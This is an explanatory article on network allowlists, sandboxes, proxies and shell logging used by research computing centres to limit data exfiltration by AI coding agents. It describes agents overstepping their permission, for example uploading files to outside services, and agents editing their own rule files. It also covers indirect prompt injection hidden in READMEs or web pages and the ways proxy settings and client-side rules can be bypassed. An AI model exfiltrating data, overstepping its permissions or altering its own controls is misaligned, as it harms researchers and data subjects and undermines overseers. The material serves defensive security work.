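# Network allowlists and shell logging as controls on data exfiltration by AI agents in research computing

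## AI agents on research computers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and a client, the part of the agent installed on the computer, carries them out. These actions include commands for the shell, the text interface through which most people operate a research computer. Researchers now run agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on university clusters to write job scripts, install software and analyse data. The agents run on the same systems as unpublished results, patient records and access keys, and they can usually open network connections. If something causes an agent to act against its user's interests, it may exfiltrate some of this material, meaning transfer it out of the environment without authorization.

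Two controls on data exfiltration predate AI agents. An outbound allowlist restricts a system's connections to listed destinations. Shell logging records the commands run on a system. How well each control works depends on the computer that hosts the agent and on how much data the agent sends out during normal work.

### Clusters and trusted research environments

Most large-scale research computing happens on shared clusters. Users sign in to a login node, which they share with everyone else working at the time, to edit files and prepare work. They submit heavy computation to a scheduler, often Slurm, which queues each job and starts it on one or more compute nodes when they are free. Login and compute nodes mount the same file system, so a file saved on one is readable from the others. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) point out in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a reference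 architecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that file permissions and the operating system's checks are often the only boundaries between users.

In Guo and colleagues' scheme, only the access zone, which holds the login nodes and data transfer nodes, connects directly to outside networks. Compute nodes sit on private networks. A centre that wants them to reach the internet, say to fetch new software versions, can add network address translation, which lets private machines share a public address, or a forward proxy, a server that makes outbound connections for other machines and can check and log each request. Guo and colleagues warn that both can be security risks and need extra care. Egress (network traffic leaving an environment) therefore varies between nodes on the same cluster. Users routinely download code and data through the login nodes, while a compute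 node may have no route out.

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a closed computing environment for sensitive data, from which results leave only after review. In the UK, TREs are also called Secure Data Environments and Data Safe Havens, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of SATRE, a TRE specification that more than 60 organisations helped to write. SATRE's *Block Outbound Internet Access* requires a TRE to block outbound internet connections by default. Under this rule, known as default deny, the system refuses a connection unless an allowlist entry permits it.

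Results leave a trusted research environment (TRE) through a separate, supervised channel. *SAFE Outputs*, from the national health data institute HDR UK, limits release to "non-disclosive" data, roughly data that reveals nothing about an individual, and calls for an airlock in which the operator checks each release. At King's College London, a Data Egress Authority accepts or rejects researchers' requests to take data out. When a project there needs temporary internet access, the college opens only the required addresses, each of which must first pass a check for reliability and relevance to the research.

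This difference determines whether an agent can run at all. Most agents depend on a model in a provider's cloud, so the client has to reach the model endpoint, the network address that receives requests for the model. That connection often works from a login node without any special setup. In a TRE, it fails until the operator adds an exception or hosts a model inside.

### One step of an agent, and what it sends out

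*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's client, and other command-line agents work in much the same way. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why last night's job failed.

1. The client assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, the current working directory and the researcher's request. It sends this to the model endpoint.
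2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, here a request to print the job's log file.
3. The client runs that command on the node, under the researcher's account, and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The client sends the longer prompt to the endpoint, and the next command comes back. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

By the fourth step, the contents of the log file have left the cluster. Some data leaves by design, because the model needs to see the result of each command before it can choose the next. *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC), lists what is sent: the user's prompt, relevant file contents, edits, command output and error messages. The client does not upload the whole project, but the user doesn't choose which parts it sends. Aalto University's *AI Agents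 on HPC* tells researchers that they do not control what reaches the remote model.

Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request self-contained, so every request also repeats the conversation so far. If the first prompt has size *p* and each step adds *d*, then *N* requests carry *Np + dN(N − 1)/2* in total, which grows with the square of the number of steps. With an illustrative first prompt of 40 kilobytes and 10 more at each step, fifty requests carry about 14 megabytes, of which only 530 kilobytes is distinct material. The client eventually replaces a long history with a shorter one, which slows the growth. Still, ordinary work produces heavy traffic to the model endpoint. Unless the centre hosts the model itself, the endpoint remains a residual path, a route by which data can still leave while the allowlist is working as configured.

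Contract terms determine what happens to data after it reaches the provider. Aalto lists retention periods of up to five years for Claude and 30 days for OpenAI, and USC CARC notes that retention and training terms depend on the provider and the account. This is one practical reason a researcher's choice of account matters. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* explains that Harvard bars personal accounts and keys for agent work on its cluster and directs users to the access the university provides.

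How much an agent could send depends on what it can read. Purdue University's instructions to agents, published in Purdue RCAC's *Context Files (/etc/agents.d)*, state that an agent on a cluster acts with its user's privileges, "exactly their privileges and nothing more". That still gives the agent broad access. Aalto University warns that starting an agent in a project directory does not necessarily keep it out of the home directory, which often contains access keys. It recommends an operating-system sandbox or container that exposes only the project's files. The container has to be configured to do this. Purdue's standard configuration makes the home, scratch and project directories available inside every container, so Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations* advises users who need isolation to turn those mounts off and keep the client's approval prompts on.

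Some researchers run the client on a laptop and let it operate the cluster over a remote connection. The model traffic then leaves from the laptop, so the cluster's allowlist does not apply to it. Any network restriction on that traffic has to be placed on the laptop or its network.

### Compromised agents and the two kinds of loss

A compromised agent is one that acts against its user's interest because of injected instructions or malicious code, or because it pursues a task beyond its permitted scope.

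Injected instructions usually reach an agent through indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Aalto University says they may be hidden in a software package's README file, a GitHub comment or a web page. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to install a tool by following its documentation, where a stranger has added a line instructing the agent to send a file elsewhere. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* lists exfiltration among the actions attackers can request this way.

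Malicious code can run even when the model behaves properly. The model may install a package from a public registry under a name that closely copies the intended one, and the package's code then runs with the researcher's permissions. Research software is widely exposed to this risk. Guo and colleagues cite an R data-mining package with 150 dependencies, any of which could in principle contain malicious code. Aalto advises installing software before the agent starts and avoiding the most recent releases.

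The remaining cause is the agent's own behaviour, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked by a researcher to read a file in an unfamiliar format may find no suitable program on the cluster and upload the file to an outside conversion service without permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats behaviour risks as a separate category from the risks of excessive privilege and poor configuration.

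An allowlist handles all of these alike, since it checks only where a connection is going. The type of data the agent tries to take matters more. A terabyte of research data needs over two hours on a link of one gigabit per second, and a transfer of that size stands out in network records. An access key is a few kilobytes at most and fits inside a single ordinary request. Volume alarms therefore help with bulk data but are almost useless for keys. A centre can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, whereas nobody can recall a copied set of patient records. Centres should therefore store keys where the agent cannot read them, give each key as few rights as possible, and replace keys regularly. A stolen key that still works can also give access to the bulk data.

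### Preventing and recording

A network allowlist blocks unapproved connections before data leaves and doesn't need anyone to be watching, but someone has to write the rules in advance, and rules that are too tight stop legitimate work. Shell logging can capture actions that no one foresaw, but it doesn't stop them, so its value depends on who reads the log and how soon. Staff who see an entry within minutes may be able to cancel an exposed key before anyone uses it, but if patient records were copied, the entry mostly helps staff identify whom to notify.

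Instructions to the model neither block exfiltration nor record it. A file that tells an agent never to read private keys makes it less likely to read them, but the model may follow an injected instruction instead. The University of Southern California calls its own file of this kind guidance rather than a hard stop, and pairs it with fixed permission rules and a check before each action. The University of Arizona does not accept safeguards that exist only in prompts as human oversight.

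Many centres already log some user activity. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* states that the centre routinely logs the software modules users load, the applications they run and the contents of their batch job scripts. The stated purpose is to understand performance and resource use, so the logs may lack details needed to investigate a leak.

### How centres differ in 2026

University centres differ considerably in their positions on agents, and Arizona's is the strictest of the four considered here. University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* prohibits unattended agents on the university's clusters and requires a user's explicit approval before an agent runs system commands or submits jobs. It defines an autonomous workflow as one in which an agent may act repeatedly, without individual human approval, until it meets an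 objective or threshold. That definition covers the most common way of using a coding agent, letting it edit a program, run it, read the error and try again. The university still permits coding assistants that only suggest or edit code under supervision, and it allows users to run language models as research workloads. The summary table in its *Agentic AI* also prohibits agents that start other agents.

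Arizona restricts agents because they can start large numbers of processes or jobs, delete data and use up shared resources, and because their behaviour is probabilistic and hard to reconstruct after an incident. The difficulty of reconstructing their behaviour is as much a reason for better logging as for prohibition, and the university does ask users to help investigators work out what an agent did. Staff may stop an agent based on its observed behaviour alone, before they know what the user intended. The actions that the policy forbids agents from ever taking unsupervised include transmitting protected or restricted research data.

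Purdue describes its stance on AI agents as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* notes that researchers already use agents on its clusters, and that agents make errors such as writing a job script for a scheduler the centre does not run or using a path on the wrong file system. The centre therefore gives agents accurate descriptions of each cluster. Purdue RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* records that Purdue has withdrawn the settings files it once published, which leaves permissions to the user.

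Lentner (2026), a Purdue scientist, defends this position more fully in the talk *Hello Computer*, with the working hypothesis that agents are "mostly harmless" once a centre shapes their context. He argues that agents speed up familiar errors without making them larger, and that existing limits already contain the damage: storage and job quotas, caps on memory and processor use, and restrictions on administrator rights over the shared file system. This argument is persuasive for deleted files and exhausted allocations, but less so for exfiltration, because none of those limits restricts where data can go. For leaked keys, Lentner relies on narrow rights and regular replacement, which reduce the harm after a leak. Purdue also advises giving agents more freedom in research tasks, where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, and reviewing every command in operations such as moving or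 deleting data. That division works for accidental errors, but a compromised agent could exfiltrate data during a research task without causing a job failure that would reveal it.

The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) and the University of Wisconsin–Madison give advice on using AI agents. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants* tells users not to switch on the mode that runs commands without asking, so that a person can catch a runaway submission loop or a recursive delete before it happens. It permits light work on login nodes but tells users to run heavy commands through the scheduler. It warns against searching from the top of the file system, which slows the shared servers for everyone. It also advises keeping agents out of any directory that holds private keys, passwords or restricted or embargoed material, because the client may send what it reads to a cloud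 model.

Wisconsin's Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) wants agents to help prepare and troubleshoot jobs, not run the scientific work directly. It asks users to review commands before they run, start agents in a specific project directory, and avoid leaving them unattended for long periods. CHTC is mostly concerned with problems on shared machines, such as excess temporary files, repeated queries to the scheduler, and background services that keep running after the user has finished. It also holds users responsible for any credentials their agents expose, and the other three centres similarly hold users responsible for what agents do under their accounts.

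To prevent data loss, all four rely heavily on the user to keep secrets out of the agent's reach and to review at least the riskier commands. Such approval is a preventive control that depends on the user's attention, and Purdue RCAC itself notes that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them. Even a careful user may not notice that an ordinary installation command installs a malicious package. Restricting outgoing connections reduces this risk because the restriction applies to the package's traffic whether or not the user noticed anything.

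## How an outbound allowlist works

An outbound allowlist blocks any connection a program tries to open unless the connection matches an entry on the list. This policy, called default deny, means nobody has to predict where a compromised agent might send data.

A denylist permits traffic to every destination except those it names. Product labels can reverse the two terms. Docker's *Network policies*, the guide to an experimental version of its agent sandboxes (environments that confine a program and everything it starts), uses "allowlist mode" for allowing all traffic apart from listed exceptions and "denylist mode" for default deny. New sandboxes in that version started in "allowlist mode" and blocked only private and local addresses.

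Docker's *Local policy*, which covers a newer version, describes three presets instead. Open allows everything, Balanced denies by default but allows a list of common development sites, and Locked Down denies everything, including the model endpoint, so an agent cannot work until someone adds that endpoint to the allowlist. With any product, an administrator needs to know what happens to a connection that matches no rule.

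### One request, from name lookup to log entry

Normally, a program that downloads code from GitHub first looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numeric IP address. The program connects to that address, agrees on encryption keys in a handshake, and sends its request inside the encrypted connection. A forward proxy changes the order, because the program gives the name to the proxy and leaves the lookup to it. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* sets out the sequence for OpenShell, the company's sandbox software for agents:

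1. The program asks for a connection to GitHub on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. This request carries the host name and port in readable form.
2. The proxy compares the host, the port and the program making the call with its policy. If no entry matches all three, it refuses the connection, and nothing has left the machine.
3. After a match, the proxy looks up the name and checks the resulting address. It always rejects addresses that point back to the machine itself, and it rejects private-network addresses unless the policy allows for them.
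4. The program begins the encrypted handshake. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate from an authority that the sandbox trusts, and makes its own encrypted connection to GitHub. It can now read what passes between the two.
5. The program sends its request, which has a method (GET to fetch something, POST or PUT to send something), a path and sometimes a body. The proxy confirms that the host in the request is the one it approved, then compares the method and path with any rules for that host. It forwards the request or returns a 403 error, the standard code for "forbidden".
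6. The proxy logs the decision.

The log entry for a refused request can be specific. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, an agent tries to write a file to a repository that its policy makes read-only, and the log entry gives the method (PUT), the path of the file, the host and port, the policy that applied and the reason for the refusal. If the proxy refuses at step 2, the entry has no method or path because the program has not sent them yet.

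Other proxies record less. Docker's older log, for example, keeps one summary line per host, with the matching rule, the time of the latest request and the number of requests. That is enough for adjusting the allowlist, but an investigator would need another record to find the time of each request to the model endpoint.

Many proxies also skip the decryption in step 4. They approve the name and port, then pass encrypted bytes in both directions until the connection closes. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer's account of confining agents in a virtual machine on a Mac, describes using the open-source proxy Squid this way. In this setup, Squid logs each refused attempt as TCP_DENIED but cannot record the requests inside an allowed connection.

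### What each kind of rule can act on

The steps above expose different information, and each kind of rule depends on one part of it.

| Rule | Information it uses | What it cannot distinguish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | Numeric destination of the traffic | Services that share an address | Keeping up with changing addresses |
| Domain name | Host name in the proxy request or DNS lookup | Different accounts and actions at the same host | A proxy or a name-aware firewall |
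| Program | Executable that opened the connection | Different scripts run by the same program | Software on the node itself, and upkeep after updates |
| HTTP method and path | The request after decryption | Harmless and sensitive content in a permitted request | Certificates, and exceptions for incompatible software |

An IP rule is the simplest to enforce, since the operating system's firewall can apply it to any kind of traffic. But cloud services change their addresses and often share them. The developer at INNOQ stopped approving addresses one by one, partly because she could not tell which site each belonged to. IP rules suit internal services with fixed addresses, and some traffic has no better option. For example, Docker's newer sandboxes allow SSH (the protocol for remote logins) only through a rule that gives an address and port.

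Domain rules are readable and stay valid when addresses change. A proxy takes the name from the connection request, while a name-aware firewall watches DNS answers and permits the addresses they contain. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, compares support for such firewalls on the three large commercial services for Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across many machines. Microsoft's is a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each group of containers. Google's accepts at most 50 addresses per name. Amazon's built-in network policy has no name rules, so the operator must add other software or force traffic through a proxy.

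Products also differ in how they match domains. In Docker's older syntax, a rule for a domain does not cover its subdomains, and a wildcard rule for the subdomains does not cover the domain itself. Squid covers both with a single entry that starts with a dot. Products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Suppose one rule blocks every subdomain of lab.example and another allows data.lab.example. Docker's older proxy follows the more specific rule and allows connections to data.lab.example, while Docker's cloud sandboxes give deny rules precedence and block them. An administrator who copies a list from one product to another should check how the new product handles subdomains and conflicting rules.

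Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating an allowlist entry for a domain as a grant of every function available at that domain. A wildcard extends the grant to every matching domain. For example, Docker's Balanced preset includes a wildcard for Microsoft's cloud file storage, which covers every Microsoft customer's storage account. An entry for the centre's own account would be much narrower.

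Program rules narrow an entry by tying a destination to a tool, so that, for instance, only Git can reach the code host. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, the guide to a package built on OpenShell, explains that the software gets the program's location from the kernel and ignores the name the program gives itself. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the file on first use and refuses connections if the file later changes, so a legitimate update requires restarting the sandbox. Program rules are less useful for interpreted languages, because a rule that names Python covers every Python script on the system.

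Method and path rules can allow an agent to read from a host while blocking it from writing there. NemoClaw's preset for the Python package index permits only requests that fetch data, so an agent can install packages but not publish them. Decrypting traffic also lets the proxy insert an access key into approved requests, so the agent never has to hold the real key.

The difficulty with a decrypting proxy lies mostly in certificates. Programs have to trust the proxy's certificates, and many keep their own list of trusted authorities. OpenShell creates an authority for each sandbox and configures common tools such as Git, curl and Node to trust it. Java programs usually keep a separate list, so a centre may have to configure those itself. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, and some servers require one from the client. Neither works through a decrypting proxy, so both Docker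 and NVIDIA let administrators exempt individual hosts from decryption, and the proxy then checks only the host's name and port. NVIDIA had to exempt npm, the JavaScript package registry, in its own preset because of a compatibility problem. The proxy also handles passwords and research data in readable form, so it needs at least as much protection as the node.

The developer at INNOQ avoided decryption because she did not want to create a certificate and configure the programs in the sandbox to trust it. Her domain list needed only 12 entries for everyday programming. Her choice seems sensible for one developer with few secrets in the sandbox. There is a stronger case for decryption when an agent can access sensitive data and must use a host that also accepts uploads from anyone.

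### A policy for one agent, and four requests

The following policy is a shortened version of NVIDIA's sample, in OpenShell's format. It lets an agent use its model and download one project's code. Host names ending in .example are placeholders.

```yaml
network_policies:
  model:
    name: model
    endpoints:
      - host: model.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
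        access: full
    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/local/bin/claude }

  project_code:
    name: project-code
    endpoints:
      - host: code.example
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/lab/project.git/info/refs*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
              path: "/lab/project.git/git-upload-pack"
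    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/git }
```

The path in the last rule is for downloads. It looks like an upload because Git names its services from the server's point of view: "upload-pack" sends data to the user, and "receive-pack" accepts data from the user. Both use POST, so a rule that allowed only GET would break downloads, and one that allowed POST on any path would also permit uploads.

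Suppose the agent's work leads to these four requests:

| Program | Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent client | POST to model.example | Allowed | The entry permits every method and path |
| Git | POST to code.example, path `/lab/project.git/git-receive-pack` | Refused after decryption, with a 403 error | Host, port and program match, but no rule permits this path |
| Python | Connection to code.example | Refused before name lookup | Only Git may use this host |
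| Python | Connection to convert.example | Refused before name lookup | No entry names this host |

A proxy that checked only domain names would block the last request and allow the other three, including the upload to the code host. The `enforcement: enforce` lines are also needed, because by default OpenShell applies request rules in `audit` mode, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting in `audit` mode to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to `enforce`. Before the switch, the proxy would log the upload in the second row but let it through.

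The entry for the model is the broadest part of this policy, and data can still leave through the model endpoint under any allowlist that includes it. OpenShell also allows a connection if a listed program started the program making it, so this entry covers commands that the client runs. Path rules can limit what those commands may do at the endpoint. For example, NemoClaw's profile for NVIDIA's model service allows only requests that send a prompt or list the available models.

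When a researcher needs a host that the policy omits, OpenShell can show the blocked attempt to an operator for approval. The operator then doesn't have to write every rule in advance, but an approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, even if the researcher needed the host for only one download. NVIDIA advises reviewing each request and adding recurring destinations to the written policy, with narrow rules for programs and paths.

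### Where enforcement can sit

How much protection a rule gives depends on which software applies it and who controls that software. The software can be the agent client, a sandbox on the node, the node's kernel (the core of its operating system) or a proxy outside the machine.

A client can check a command before running it and ask the user about network access, and it has more information about the task than any firewall. But *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, points out that the client can't observe or control another program once the command has started it. Approval prompts add little protection when people stop reading them, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted roughly 93% of approval requests.

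Client rules can also be unreliable on a shared cluster. Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, had told users that its clusters enforced settings files for five clients, including Claude Code and Codex, but it has since withdrawn those files. After review and testing, it concluded that a central file cannot reliably control a client that each user installs and configures.

An agent that runs with its user's permissions can change any rule that the user can change. A compromised agent may try to do so, and ordinary file permissions cannot stop it, because the operating system treats the agent and the researcher as the same account. Putting the settings file under an administrator's control solves only part of the problem, because the client that reads the file still belongs to the user. The software that enforces the rule also has to be outside the account's control. The NVIDIA red team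 therefore wants the operating system to block agents from writing to their own configuration files, with no option for the user to approve an exception through the client.

A sandbox on the node moves enforcement outside the client and covers every program the agent starts. Docker's version runs the agent in a small virtual machine and sends its traffic through a proxy on the host. When OpenShell runs on Docker or Podman, the agent's container has no network, only a private local channel to the process that checks the policy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings has no direct route out. Anthropic reports that a sandbox with network access off by default reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, so such a sandbox can also save the user time.

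A sandbox is weaker if it allows exceptions. According to Anthropic, a process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it, while the company's Cowork product was originally designed to seal the whole agent in a virtual machine, with no component able to grant exceptions. On a cluster, researchers who start the sandbox themselves can likewise start the agent without it, but a network rule on the node or beyond it still applies. Centres should also check compatibility, because OpenShell needs Linux 6.2 or a suitable backport for its file protections and does not start without them. Some other sandboxes fail open, meaning they continue without protection.

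The node's kernel can apply a firewall to all programs, including those that ignore proxy settings. A developer at INNOQ first set the usual proxy environment variables, which many tools follow but any tool can ignore. She then added kernel rules, editable only by the administrator account, that dropped outgoing traffic except to the proxy, DNS and local container networks. She allowed DNS queries to any server but planned to restrict them. NVIDIA's red team also recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated servers.

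On a login node, a kernel firewall is harder to apply to the agent alone. Linux can apply a rule to one user account, but the agent runs under the researcher's account, so the rule would restrict the researcher's downloads too. To restrict only agents, a centre can give them separate accounts, dedicated nodes or containers with their own network rules.

Kubernetes makes this separation easier because an administrator can attach rules to labelled groups of containers, called pods. In Podala Narasimha's design, agent pods start with no network access in either direction. Rules then let them reach the cluster's DNS service, an internal gateway that checks the agent's actions, and one model endpoint. The separate pods that run code written by the agent usually get no outside access. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design resists attacks or how much it slows the work,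 so it is best read as a detailed proposal. The design also depends on a network plugin that enforces the rules. Kubernetes accepts a network policy even if the installed plugin ignores it, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify enforcement before relying on it.

A proxy outside the machine is the hardest for the agent to alter, since the researcher's account normally has no rights there. One proxy can serve many nodes and keep its log out of reach of all of them. The centre still has to block every other route out, or programs can bypass the proxy. An outside proxy works well for domain rules but poorly for program rules, because it cannot identify which program opened a connection. On a shared login node, it may not be able to identify the user either, unless it requires users to identify themselves.

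In Anthropic's experience, established isolation tools held up, but an allowlist proxy that the company had written itself failed. For most research centres, this favours a widely used proxy over one they write themselves.

An organization can also set rules centrally and enforce them on each machine. Docker's *Organization governance* describes a default-deny policy that an administrator writes once for all governed developers. A developer's own allow rules then have no effect, so developers can't widen access locally. Docker's *Local policy* describes local deny rules as inactive too, but its *Policy concepts* describes them as still in force.

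### A scale for enforcement strength

The scale most directly suited to comparing these arrangements comes from georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the announcement of an open project for scoring agent sandboxes that dates from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, one of which is the network, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the levels as follows:

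| Score | Level | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | Full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative | The confined program can ignore, leave or reverse the limit | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate process applies the limit, and only an operator outside can change it | A decrypting proxy that receives all traffic through a firewall redirect |
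| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel applies a limit that even the operator cannot weaken during the session | A kernel or hypervisor network filter |
| 4 | Structural | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network interface |

A second score, from 0 to 3, rates granularity, or how finely the control can distinguish between actions. Controls that score higher on strength often score lower on granularity. Removing the network gets 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity, because the control is either on or off. A firewall with a list of addresses gets 3 for strength and 2 for granularity. A proxy that reads requests can reach 3 for granularity, but its strength is 2 or 3 depending on how traffic gets to it.

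By these definitions, Purdue's withdrawn settings files would score 1. The step from 1 to 2 matters most for a research centre, because at 2 the agent can no longer change the rule. The boundary between 2 and 3 is less clear, because the guide places ordinary Linux firewall rules at 3 even though an administrator can change them at any time, which fits its definition of 2. This hardly matters on a cluster, since administrators need to be able to correct rules and the agent does not have their rights.

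A single score can hide differences between parts of a design. OpenShell's containers have no network connection, which meets the description of level 4, but an operator can edit the proxy's forwarding policy during a session, which corresponds to level 2. The published score of 3 for Claude Code's network layer is also debatable, because the guide caps any control with an escape hatch at 1, and the per-command exceptions that Anthropic describes look like an escape hatch.

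The project covers 26 products and is labelled "pending community review", so its scores are provisional. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of the software company Coder praises the scale but notes that nearly all the product scores come from documentation, with little hands-on testing. He also explains that the taxonomy counts exfiltration as addressed only when the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2, so a strong network rule alone does not qualify. The strength score also does not measure whether the destinations on the list are well chosen. For example, a kernel firewall that permits every address on port 443 is hard for an agent to change but blocks very little.

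## Choosing what a research system may connect to

Deciding which destinations go on an allowlist is hard in research computing because projects take on new software, data sources and partners as they go along, whereas an office computer contacts much the same services every week.

In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents on Harvard's FASRC cluster used outside sources from July 7 to August 1, 2026. They monitored the login nodes and attributed a process to an agent if a known agent client had started it, directly or through another program. Of the users who ran agents, 77.2% fetched something from outside the cluster, and 13.1% did so more than a hundred times. Code hosts and package registries were the most common sources, used by 58.1% of agent users. In overlapping groups, 37.5% made other kinds of web download and 15.6%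 ran web searches. The monitor missed some very short processes, so the true shares may be a little higher. Blocking all outside connections would have interrupted most of these users within a month.

### What research software connects to

Installing software from a package repository can require access to several host names. PyPI, the Python repository, serves its index and its files from different hosts, and some packages download more files from other sites while they install. If an administrator lists only pypi.org, the installation starts and then fails. Public data archives cause similar problems because many keep their large files on separate download servers or in commercial clouds.

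If an agent may download from a code host but not upload to it, the allowlist needs rules for HTTP methods and URL paths. Collaborators' storage is even harder to control because it changes with every partnership. It also exists partly to receive data, so an allowlist entry for it has to permit uploads.

Commercial software often has to contact a licence server before it will run. Many universities keep one at a fixed internal address, so a rule allowing that address and port is enough. Fast transfer services such as Globus move large files over many parallel connections, often across a range of ports, and the other end may be at any participating institution.

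### A closed environment and an open one

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is near the closed end of the range. Its Data Safe Haven is open-source software for building a TRE in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with a separate, isolated environment for each project. The design goes back to Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019), in *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, who proposed five tiers of sensitivity with stricter controls at each step. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing security configuration* gives these rules for the tiers it runs:

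| Tier | Outbound internet | Python and R packages | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Open | Direct download | Direct download |
| 2 | Closed | Any package on PyPI or CRAN (the main R repository), through the institute's own repositories | Installed before the data arrives, or reviewed and brought in later |
| 3 | Closed | Only packages on an approved list | As for Tier 2 |

The Alan Turing Institute does not yet operate any Tier 4 environments, and its *Security objectives* describes the default controls for that tier as still under development.

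"Closed" here means a very short allowlist. Researchers' machines can reach a few domains for software and virus-definition updates, while administrators' machines can reach more. When a researcher installs a package, the request goes to a server inside the environment, never directly to PyPI. In its self-evaluation against the SATRE specification, the Alan Turing Institute says that this server runs Sonatype Nexus and fetches packages from the public repositories on request, and that the most sensitive projects use a local copy instead. Each project can have its own approved list, and the default is a small set of well-used packages with their dependencies. All the software that researchers use is open source, and the institute lets none of it contact outside licence servers.

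If the repositories don't carry a piece of software, the institute prefers to install it while the new machine still has internet access and holds no project data. The machine then moves permanently into the closed environment. Adding software later takes longer because the researcher needs temporary permission to upload it, and the institute then withdraws that permission and reviews the files before the software is installed.

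TRE operators disagree about how much an approved package list adds once outbound connections are closed. RSE TRE Community's *Safety and security of Python and R package import into TREs*, a set of workshop notes, records that one Scottish safe haven allows no access to CRAN while other sites allow full access. Some participants argued that a user could write the same harmful code inside the environment, so a package list makes harm more difficult but does not prevent it. They suggested that a TRE with sufficiently locked-down egress might allow any package and spare researchers the friction. This is a good argument about exfiltration if the outbound rules are tight. It is weaker when an agent's model endpoint is on the network allowlist, because the environment then has a busy outside connection, and an approved package list lowers the chance of malicious code running alongside it.

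Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, uses an agent sandbox for shared clusters that leaves the network open. The sandbox restricts which files an agent can read, hides access keys from it and lets it write only to the project directory and its own settings. Its *Security Policy* lists the open network as a deliberate trade-off, because agents need the network to reach their models and isolating them fully would require a separate network for the sandbox with selective forwarding, which the developers have not yet built.

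An agent's need to reach a model justifies one entry on an allowlist, not access to the whole internet. The main constraint is that the Fred Hutch project's sandbox does not yet forward traffic selectively. Adding this is a matter of engineering effort, since NVIDIA's OpenShell already does it. In the meantime, the project supplies firewall templates for restricting outbound connections and advises limiting any key an agent can read to a single service. Only an administrator can apply the templates, so a researcher who installs the sandbox alone gets file protection without network protection. File protection still helps a great deal with other projects' data and with keys, but it does not limit where the current project's data can go.

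*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes KVM-Agent, a system that also keeps the internet on by default so that agents can obtain software, dependencies and data. The agent has administrator rights inside a virtual machine, and the user's main account passwords are kept outside it. The virtual machine's own firewall blocks private network addresses, but the agent can alter it, so lasting restrictions have to be set outside the virtual machine. Nagashima considers the design suitable for research in which keeping source code confidential is not a primary requirement. The same condition is a reasonable test for the Fred Hutch approach. A group working with public data on code it will publish anyway loses little by leaving the network open, provided the agent holds only narrow, replaceable keys. A group with patient records needs something closer to the Turing Institute's design.

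### Fast transfers at the network border

Clusters built to move large datasets have a further difficulty, because inspecting traffic can slow it badly. A firewall that cannot keep up with a fast flow drops some of its packets. TCP, the protocol that carries most of this traffic, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down, and it takes longer to recover when the two ends are far apart. For a single connection using the traditional form of TCP, a standard approximation for the highest sustained rate is

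rate ≈ 1.2 × *s* / (*t* × √*p*)

where *s* is the amount of data in each packet, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the fraction of packets lost. With 1,460 bytes per packet, a round trip of 50 milliseconds and one packet lost in every 10,000, the rate is about 28 megabits per second. A terabyte would take more than three days. On a clean link of 10 gigabits per second it would take under 15 minutes. Parallel connections and newer forms of TCP reduce the damage, but a centre that has paid for a fast link has good reason to keep firewalls out of its path.

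Research institutions now widely use two arrangements to avoid such bottlenecks, according to *The Modern Research Data Portal*. A Science DMZ is a separate part of the network for machines that need fast connections, located close to the router that connects the institution to the outside. A data transfer node is a machine there for moving large files. *Science DMZ Security* (2025), from the US Department of Energy's science network, ESnet, advises against firewalls in a Science DMZ and notes that ones able to handle 100 gigabits per second can easily cost over $1 million. It recommends access lists on the router, which its forwarding hardware usually applies without slowing the traffic.

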